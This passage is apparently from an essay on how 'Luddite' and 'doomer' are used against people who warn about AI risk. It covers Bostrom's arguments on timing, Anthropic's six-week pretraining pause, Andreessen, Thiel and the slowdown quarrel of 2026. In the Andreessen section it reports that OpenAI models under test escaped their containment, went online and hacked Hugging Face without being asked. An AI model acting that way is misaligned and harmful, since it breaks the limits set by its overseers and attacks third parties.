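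More than a decade before ITIF's nominations, Nick Bostrom estimated a far larger loss from delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the possible lives lost while humanity has yet to settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. With lifetimes of about a century, each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

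Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years loses one hundredth of the total value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains the same amount. Bostrom, who had a longer future in mind, wrote that one percentage point was worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

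The argument depends on counting people who do not yet exist as fully as people who do. Many readers will reject that, and Bostrom discussed what follows if they do. Extinction would then be bad because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life, which he thought was a disaster comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Anyone with this view would also have a strong reason to want technology quickly, because people alive today could benefit only if it arrived before they died. ITIF's argument was about living patients and workers, so it is fairer to judge it by this view.

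### Sixty million deaths a year

About 60 million people die each year. If a powerful AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. Roughly 8 billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point.

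That supposition makes the strongest possible case for speed. If the AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths, and a reduction in risk of less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify the delay. The AI that Atkinson described, which improves diagnoses and weather forecasts, would probably prevent even fewer deaths.

Counting years of life instead of lives can also change the answer. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life (60 million people times 10 years), while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose about 3.2 billion (80 million people times 40 years). But if AI could stop ageing, the old would gain as much as the young, and the comparison would again be 60 million lives against 80 million.

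The most important assumption is that waiting makes AI safer. If it does not, people die because of the delay and nothing is gained. Waiting could even raise the risk if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzed this problem in detail, counting only people now alive. He compared developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejected the comparison with Russian roulette.

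In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives them an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 percent. If successful AI would raise the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33 percent.

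The 97 percent figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and almost any gamble seems worth taking to someone who is otherwise sure to die. It doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting a few years would reduce it. When Bostrom added the option of waiting, the best delay was usually under ten years, and longer only when the risk began very high and safety research made slow progress. Very fast and very slow progress both favoured an early launch, because very fast progress soon removes the risk and very slow progress means waiting achieves little.

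The length of these delays depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, to match the average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is about one in 130, because the world's population is fairly young. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. If one person in 40 dies each year, the loss from waiting that year is up to 2.5 points, so waiting is hardly worthwhile. At the present death rate, the loss is about 0.8 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for about nine years. For people now alive, the right delay lies between these two results, because their death rate will rise as they age.

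Bostrom also expected safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study it directly. He therefore often recommended moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before using the system widely. He found that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. An effective treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would justify a much longer wait.

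Bostrom, whose 2014 book ITIF had blamed for spreading fear, later made a better argument for speed than ITIF did. But his argument does not support the complaint about warnings. He takes seriously, at every step, the possibility that AI will kill everyone, and the delay he recommends depends on the size of that risk, which people can estimate only if they discuss it. In his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had left out other important considerations, the largest of which is future generations, the consideration that had decided the matter for him in 2003.

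### Anthropic's six-week delay

Concern about risk delayed some AI training in November 2026, and forecasters estimated the effect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

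The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, put the announcement into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but considers this slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. The figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured the actual delay.

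Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors and Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that the delay set Anthropic back even less than it seemed, because the company had perhaps just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

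Other measures would have larger effects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies may use for research to make AI more capable.

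| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | about a year to runaway self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

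All these estimates come from people who think AI should slow down, and depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development. The estimates suggest that delaying AI by even a year would require strictly limiting the companies' research.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. A few hours of trading prove little, but ITIF's argument suggests the shares should have fallen.

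The loss of life from the delay is also small. If the delay postponed AI's benefits by three days, and AI would have prevented every death in the world during those days, about half a million more people would die. The extra work on security and alignment would offset those deaths if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.006 of a percentage point.

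## Who has used the word since 2016, as an accusation and as a chosen name

Atkinson's final complaint about Musk and Hawking was that their tone scared people. Between 2023 and 2026, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors went much further. They likened people who warn about AI to a doomsday cult, called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, and claimed that talk of existential risk was preparing the way for the Antichrist. Accusers in these years seldom said "Luddite" and more often said "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Meanwhile, several writers who want workers to have more power over the machines they use called themselves Luddites, and some of them regard talk of extinction as advertising.

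### Marc Andreessen's essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described the public debate about AI as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and called the people who expected a catastrophe "doomers". He did not call them Luddites; the closest he came was linking to Wikipedia's article on the Luddites in a passage about the fear of losing jobs to machines. SiliconANGLE (2023) nevertheless reported that, in his view, "the Luddites come out of the woodwork" with every new technology, so some readers probably thought the word was his.

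Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrowed an idea that economists had developed from American alcohol prohibition in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, while "bootleggers" profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists really believe AI may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that keep out smaller competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis, when a law meant to restrain them left them larger.

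This theory allows for warnings that are sincere and even correct. But Andreessen added that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger as well. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that by this test Andreessen's own enthusiasm should count for little, because his firm makes money when AI companies grow. He also complained that Andreessen had promised to consider the doomers' arguments on their merits and then called them names. Jacobs himself saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

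Andreessen briefly argued that AI would not cause extinction. He wrote that AI is not alive and that evolution has not prepared it to fight for survival, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anybody. His point about life does not answer Bostrom, because a chess program is not alive either and still defends its king. Andreessen also asked what evidence could prove the fear wrong. That demand for testable predictions was fairer, and researchers now have some relevant evidence. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports OpenAI's disclosure that models it was testing had escaped the closed system meant to contain them, gone online and hacked Hugging Face, where programmers share code. According to Amodei, nobody had asked them to attack those targets. The incident falls far short of killing everyone, but it is evidence against Andreessen's comparison of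 AI to a toaster.

Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), was angrier. It used "Luddite" once, in saying that technology and markets had been improving life for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". That remark was about opponents of markets and machines in general. Later in the essay, he referred to people who warn about AI in a list of names for what he called a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list begins with "existential risk" and also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

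Atkinson had supported research on AI safety while objecting to scaring the public, but Andreessen objected to managing risk at all. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". He also insisted that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of murder. Historians usually trace the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of proof is no reason to delay action against a serious danger, to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s, but Andreessen claimed that people had invented it to stop nuclear power.

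The manifesto also named "deceleration" as an enemy. Online enthusiasts who call themselves effective accelerationists had already shortened the word to "decel", an insult that means roughly what ITIF meant by "Luddite".

### Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance and data company Palantir, gave four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, and recordings soon reached journalists. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that in the first lecture, on 15 September, he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." Greta is Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner. Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence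 for more than twenty years and wants an international treaty to stop companies from building it. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in the second lecture Thiel added Nick Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

Thiel had begun funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2005, according to *The Optimist*, a book about OpenAI quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. The next year they started an annual conference at Stanford with Ray Kurzweil. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Nate Soares was running when he sat on ITIF's panel in 2015. Gizmodo treats the funding as a joke at Thiel's expense. The funding doesn't refute Thiel, since he could have come to regret it, but he can hardly have mistaken Yudkowsky for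 someone who had always disliked computers.

ITIF thought that warnings would cost AI researchers some of their funding. Thiel thinks that they could cost everyone their freedom. He starts from what he calls a "plot hole" in novels about the Antichrist, which never explain convincingly how one person takes over the world. The Washington Stand quotes his solution, which is that the Antichrist would "talk about existential risk nonstop" and demand regulation. The argument seems to have four steps:

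1. A danger to the whole human race appears to justify any power that would prevent it.
2. Stopping a technology everywhere takes a power that reaches everywhere, because a single country that refused could build it alone.
3. A government with that reach would have no rivals, and nobody could leave it.
4. Frightened people might therefore accept a permanent tyranny from a leader who promises them "peace and safety".

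Little of this depends on theology. Virginia Postrel said in 2000 that Joy's ban would mean watching every garage and basement, and Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that suppressing AI might take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". Bostrom also supplied some material in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argued that if an invention ever let small groups easily destroy civilisation, preventing this might require extremely thorough surveillance and strong global governance. Thiel's claim that such people "argue for world government to stop science" caricatures Bostrom, who made a conditional argument and discussed the danger of tyranny, but Thiel did not invent the link to world government.

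A permanent world tyranny would be an existential risk, as Bostrom defines the term. Thiel is therefore comparing one existential risk with another, which is a more serious argument than his remark about Luddites suggests. The comparison depends largely on how powerful AI will become. Thiel has said that fears of an AI apocalypse deserve to be taken seriously, but he has also guessed that AI will matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. If that guess is right, almost any worldwide restriction looks like a pretext, though somebody who expects machines that can outthink every human being would see the same restriction as a small burden compared with the danger.

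The weakest step in the argument is from a treaty to a world government. Countries have banned biological weapons, phased out ozone-destroying chemicals and admitted nuclear inspectors while keeping their own armies, courts and elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, makes this point about the Paris climate agreement, which sets targets that national legislatures carry out and voters can reverse. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because ordinary businesses use the same chips and a country that cheated might gain a great deal. Its inspectors would probably need more power than nuclear inspectors have, but that is still very different from a state that nobody can escape.

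A tyrant of the kind Thiel fears would also need surveillance technology, which Palantir sells. He partly conceded this in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’*, where he is quoted as saying that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted". His use of the Bible is doubtful too. In the verse he cites for the slogan "peace and safety", destruction comes suddenly while people are saying those words, and most readers take this as a warning against complacency. Few people would call Yudkowsky complacent, since his latest book, written with Soares, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky replied, in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, that authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief.

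Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and published two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by July he had extended the argument to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI. Thiel presents Thunberg, Yudkowsky and the pope as well-meaning but unwitting helpers. Atkinson had said something similar in 2016, when he conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites but accused them of giving Luddites "aid and comfort". Such an accusation is very hard to answer because the accuser has already allowed for the accused person's good intentions. Lichtenberg objects that it also ends the discussion, since nobody can debate the details of a regulation with someone who thinks the regulation serves the Antichrist.

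### The slowdown quarrel of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies became targets themselves. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published his call for companies to slow down. According to AFP, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right".

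*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was on the same side. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Zuckerberg wrote that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faced "significant liability" if they did harm. Huang said that market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". The dispute was about who should set the speed, and neither Zuckerberg nor Huang called anyone a Luddite in the remarks Huamani quotes.

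Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works less well for the dangers Amodei described. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is more than most companies could pay. Liability would not work at all for extinction, because nobody would be alive to sue.

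David Sacks, a technology investor who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, was much ruder. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) approvingly quotes his reply that if Amodei wanted to stop, he should stop, without asking anyone's permission and without suspending antitrust law so that companies could "form a cartel". The article also advises the executives to "shut up and code" and recalls that President Truman called Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, a "crybaby scientist". Andreessen had used the same story in 2023. Trump, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers.

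Observer Today's *Dems latch on to high drama of AI* (2026), an opinion column in a local newspaper in New York State, said the Luddites were back after more than 200 years in obscurity, "this time in the guise of" Barack Obama, Democratic lawmakers and their "fellow travelers in Silicon Valley". The word had hardly been obscure, since its use grew quickly after 1960. The column was an exception, as more prominent critics of the slowdown chose other words.

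Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, collected many of those words in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He used keyword searches and AI tools to gather more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Those he names include calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". "Luddite" is not among the lines of attack Johnston names. Calling someone a Luddite suggests that they don't understand machines, which may be why the insult was less useful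 against people who had just left AI companies or were still running them.

### The accusation that the warnings are a sales pitch

Sacks also accused the companies of self-interest, which is almost the opposite of calling someone a Luddite. He wrote that they should stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic". He argued that a serious cyberattack by one of their models would expose them to enormous lawsuits, that customers dislike models that behave unpredictably, and that giving up some power for reliability was "simply good business" after the Hugging Face break-in. A year earlier he had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the interests of the companies they regulate.

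Critics on the left had been suspicious for longer. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described a separate camp, including many academics, that dismissed both the optimists and the people who wanted a pause as "AI hype". Some of them use the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. In the week after Amodei's essay, Leigh Phillips argued against these critics in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Many on the left were dismissing warnings from Senator Bernie Sanders and from whistleblowers at the AI companies as hype. Phillips wanted unions and governments to confront AI's dangers together, without treating whistleblowers as "tech bros".

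*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the corporate-plot accusation. The first is that companies say their product could kill everyone so that customers will conclude it is capable enough for office work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which politicians decide that only a few large companies can be trusted with such a dangerous product.

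Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks all three are clearly false. He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe at 10 percent or more. Other people risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

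Alexander also shows that Amodei's worries are older than his company. A 62-page transcript records him debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to "make them cooperate". This was four years before Anthropic existed and nine years before he asked the industry to slow down together.

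This is convincing evidence that the warnings are sincere, with a few qualifications. Alexander is not neutral, since he and Kokotajlo wrote a well-known AI forecast together. He also lists Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, among the experts with no tie to a large AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for about ten years until 2023. And people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Even so, it is unlikely that thousands of academics are secretly helping OpenAI with its marketing. But a sincere proposal can still harm competitors. Andreessen's Baptists were sincere too, and a licensing system designed by honest people could still favour companies with large legal departments.

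The accusations of Luddism and of salesmanship are hard to combine, because a Luddite wants less AI and a salesman wants people to buy more of it. A real opponent of AI would support rules that hurt his own company, and would keep warning people if he had no company. Someone using fear as advertising would warn people loudly and then fight any rule that cost him money. The sales-pitch accusation therefore fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he sells books but no AI, and "Luddite" is similarly hard to apply to Amodei, whose company was still training new models.

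Regulatory capture is easier to reconcile with wanting less AI. A cartel restricts output so that its members can charge more, and a large AI company might be happy with slower progress overall if it kept a bigger share of the market. So somebody can consistently believe that Amodei wants AI to slow down and that he would profit from it. Two claims in a Washington Free Beacon editorial are harder to reconcile. It endorses Sacks's claim that greater reliability is "just giving customers what they want", then warns that pacing AI together with China would give up America's lead. These are consistent only if customers want much less caution than Amodei does.

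Events since September have partly tested Sacks's challenge to Amodei to go ahead and stop. In November Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for a law or for its competitors, though a cynic could call so short a delay publicity. Amodei has also asked for government power to block dangerous models, which could block Anthropic's own. It would be unusual for a salesman to want that, although Anthropic could bear the cost of proving a model safe more easily than a small company could.

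Accusers can have commercial motives as well. Johnston found that many accounts promoting the backlash had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. They included Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-backed advocacy group. He also found active commentators with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who called the fears industry hype. He concluded that the accusation of running an organised influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

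His evidence shows that people with money at stake worked hard to spread the backlash. It does not show how much of the backlash they produced, because he chose accounts that were already promoting it. The sudden increase after Coxon's resignation is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so many people would have argued about it anyway. Johnston admits that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. A similar study of those groups would probably find many connections between them.

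### People who call themselves Luddites

*Get with the times* (Bowman, 2026) notes that people often use "Luddite" as an insult for technophobes and "digital dinosaurs". Many people also jokingly call themselves Luddites. *The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word* (Thomas, 2026) is an imaginary interview in a left-wing newsletter. The ghost complains about people who call themselves Luddites because they cannot update a spreadsheet, and equally about people who say "I'm not a Luddite" because they love self-driving cars. By July 2026, Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) was recommending the name to its readers.

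The writers who did most to revive the name take it from the history of work. The neo-Luddites of the 1990s had mostly objected to whole technologies, such as computers and television. Brian Merchant, the journalist who blames the British state for the Luddites' bad reputation, published *Blood in the Machine* in 2023. One of its main characters is George Mellor, a cropper hanged for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall. Merchant compares the mill owners with companies such as Amazon and Uber. He likes the phrase "Machinery hurtful to Commonality", which the 1812 letter to the cloth finisher near Holmfirth used for the machinery it wanted ended, and which leaves room for machinery that does no such harm.

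Merchant saw the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 as a modern success for this approach. The contract that ended the strike let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but a studio could not force them to use it or cut a writer's credit by treating a machine's draft as the original work. The framework knitters had wanted something similar when they accepted the wide frame for pantaloons but objected to it for cheap stockings.

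Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, wrote *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) partly to turn other Marxists into Luddites. Many Marxists have hoped that automation would eventually free people from work. Mueller argues that employers often choose machines because they give managers more control, and that workers learn to organise by resisting them. He calls for a "decelerationist" politics that would slow technological change. Two years later Andreessen listed deceleration among his enemies.

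Jathan Sadowski, who teaches at Monash University in Australia, titled his 2025 book *The Mechanic and the Luddite*. He thinks critics of technology need both the mechanic's understanding of how a machine works and the Luddite's understanding of why somebody built it and whose interests it serves. He would keep the machines that serve most people and dismantle some of those that mainly serve their owners.

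These writers differ in emphasis, but they all want workers to have a say before an employer installs a new system, and all think it matters who owns the machines. Their programme shares a problem with the knitters' rules, which protected trained men but harmed women, untrained workers and poor customers. If today's screenwriters or drivers could veto a machine, they might also use the veto against newcomers and customers. A union contract is a reasonable way to divide the gains between a company and its employees, but it does not represent anyone else's interests.

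Some present-day Luddites are not interested in ownership. The Luddite Club, which teenagers in Brooklyn started in the early 2020s, is mainly about giving up smartphones and social media. Its members meet to read, draw and talk, and smartphone companies could ignore them more easily than studios could ignore striking writers.

Some self-described Luddites are suspicious of the people whom others call Luddites for warning about AI. In a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, Merchant argued that the companies selling AI wanted the public to fear it, because a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful. Another reason is political. Warnings about a machine escaping human control make AI researchers and the officials who supervise them seem most important. Such warnings can draw attention away from employers who use machines to cut pay, and from the workers and unions who matter most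 in that dispute.

Gizmodo describes a related group of critics who think AI is little more than an advanced autocorrect with no intelligence of its own. It mentions the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who has put more emphasis on AI's cost, its environmental damage and the other research it crowds out. These harms are real whether or not AI is intelligent. But the autocorrect comparison has become very hard to defend now that AI systems break into computer networks without help and do days of skilled work. The comparison also weakens the case for workers, because a machine is a bigger threat to their jobs if it can do them well.

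The two concerns are compatible, as Phillips argues. The January 2015 letter on AI research listed both employment and the control of very capable systems. Someone who wants a union to bargain over AI and someone who wants a government to slow it down could support many of the same laws, including rules that let workers at AI companies report dangers. They would disagree about a system that was safe, publicly owned and much better than people at everything.

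### Anti-technology violence

The original Luddites broke machines and a few of them committed murder, so the word can suggest violence even when nobody intends it to. In July 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs 2026) reported a warning about people who might attack technology companies. The experts partly blamed AI enthusiasts, because people who hear that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives may become desperate. Warnings of extinction could plausibly have the same effect on somebody who believed them and saw no lawful way to help.

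That possibility is a reason for campaigners to offer people something lawful to do, and for companies to stop telling workers they have no choice. It does not make either group responsible for an attack it neither planned nor encouraged. Yet the photograph with Combs's article shows a protest against AI in Frederick, Maryland, and protesting is one of the lawful alternatives to violence.

Andreessen blurred a similar distinction in June 2023, when he wrote that the AI Baptists were already "calling for physical violence". The articles he linked to included one by Yudkowsky in *Time*. In it, Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement to stop the training of very powerful AI, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike. The proposal is alarming and could start a war, but it is about how governments should enforce a treaty, and it gives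 no support to a private person who wants to burn down an office.

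## Whether the label fits people who favour most technology

Yudkowsky would let governments bomb an illegal data centre, but he also champions nuclear power. Accusers have used "Luddite" in several senses, and whether it fits someone with both views depends on which sense is meant.

The simplest meaning of "Luddite" is a person who dislikes technology in general. ITIF meant this in December 2015 when it wrote that neo-Luddites had swapped sledgehammers for "bad ideas". It also sent readers to a website, DoYouLikeProgress.org, to test how much they supported technological progress. The definition that Price reported covers anyone who tries to hold back new technologies, however they feel about technology. That includes a car dealer who loves gadgets but lobbies against Tesla. The history of the actual Luddites suggests another meaning, a person who resists particular machines because those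 machines harm people who had no say in the matter. In January 2016, Atkinson made a different accusation, that Musk and Hawking were helping Luddites without being Luddites themselves.

ITIF's definition is too broad to be much use by itself. It covers any government that keeps an untested drug off the market, because that holds back a new technology. In ACM Ubiquity, Perelman recalled arguing in his paper for the Commerce Department workshop that people who praise innovation regardless of its purpose would have to count terrorist and criminal networks among the world's best innovators. An accuser has to say which technology someone is holding back, so the answers below name it. There, "frontier AI" means the most capable systems of the day.

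| | Dislikes technology in general | Tries to hold back a new technology | Resists a machine for harming people who had no say | Helps opponents of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Hawking, 2015 | No | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | Possibly, but Atkinson gave no example |
| Russell and Tegmark, 2015 | No | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | Little sign of it |
| Russell and Tegmark, 2023–2025 | No | Frontier AI, then superintelligence | The same | More plausibly |
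| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2023–2025 | No | Frontier AI | Frontier AI | Possibly |
| Amodei, 2026 | No | Frontier AI, by slowing it | Partly, since he also builds it | Possibly |

### What the accused favour

Nobody in the table dislikes technology in general. Musk makes rockets and electric cars, and his comments on AI in 2015 were often vaguer than his reputation suggests. When CNBC asked what people should use AI for, he answered "I don't know" and added that "we should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad". City AM's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award* quotes Hawking's worry that a superintelligent machine would be "extremely good at accomplishing its goals" when those goals differed from people's. Musk's suggestion of regulatory oversight might have slowed AI a little, but neither man asked anyone to stop developing it. Both wanted to ban autonomous weapons,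 but ITIF had a separate nomination for that, so its definition of a Luddite did not fit them on the charge for which they won.

On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer to the question "Are you anti-technology?" with "No". They list things they favour, including nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), raising human intelligence, and trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They would also let customers who understand the dangers risk their own lives on a "mad invention", which is more permissive than American law on medicines.

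Yudkowsky and Soares even approve of some technology that harmed people who had not agreed to it. They blame London's heavy coal burning during industrialisation for many cases of lung cancer, but they applaud it because industry raised everyone's standard of living. The machine-breakers of 1812 were among the people industrialisation harmed. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore closer to the mill owners than to the croppers on the dispute that gave the Luddites their name, even though they want to stop more AI than anyone else in the table.

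In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on how AI could improve the world, Amodei rejected the word "doomer" and said he talked about risks because they were all that stood between people and a very good future. He thought regulation or misplaced fear had held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, and that bureaucracy slows clinical trials unnecessarily. He hoped genetic engineering would help produce a second Green Revolution in farming. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned in a darker sequel, published in January 2026, that governments, companies and the public were badly underestimating the dangers, but still insisted he was optimistic.

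Amodei used "Luddite" in much the way ITIF does. He worried that some people would refuse AI's benefits, as happens in "the anti-vaccine movement, or Luddite movements more generally", and might fall so far behind that they became an underclass. He expected the problem to fade, because most people complain about new technology and then adopt it. He wrote that opposition mainly holds back technologies, such as nuclear power, that depend on collective political decisions, and two years later he asked for such a decision to slow AI.

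Amodei's essay also supports an objection that the accusers have made too little of. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them and invents new methods, and he thinks that discoveries as important as the gene-editing technique CRISPR could come ten or more times as often. If he is right, anyone who slows AI also slows medicine, farming and clean energy, whereas a state that bans red light cameras leaves every other technology alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's support for nuclear power and for raising human intelligence is therefore weaker evidence of their enthusiasm for technology than it appears, because the AI they want to stop might have delivered both much sooner.

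They would answer that dead people get no benefit from faster research. Others hope that less ambitious AI can do most of the research. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who supports banning superintelligence, wants companies to develop "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" but not autonomous machines smarter than people. Amodei's virtual biologist would work by itself for days or weeks and outperform Nobel Prize winners, which is close to what Moore wants to ban. How much research the safer tools could do is uncertain, and how much the exception would hold back research depends heavily on it.

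### From "not to slow down" to a prohibition

In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark wrote that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue. ITIF's definition did not fit their position on AI in general.

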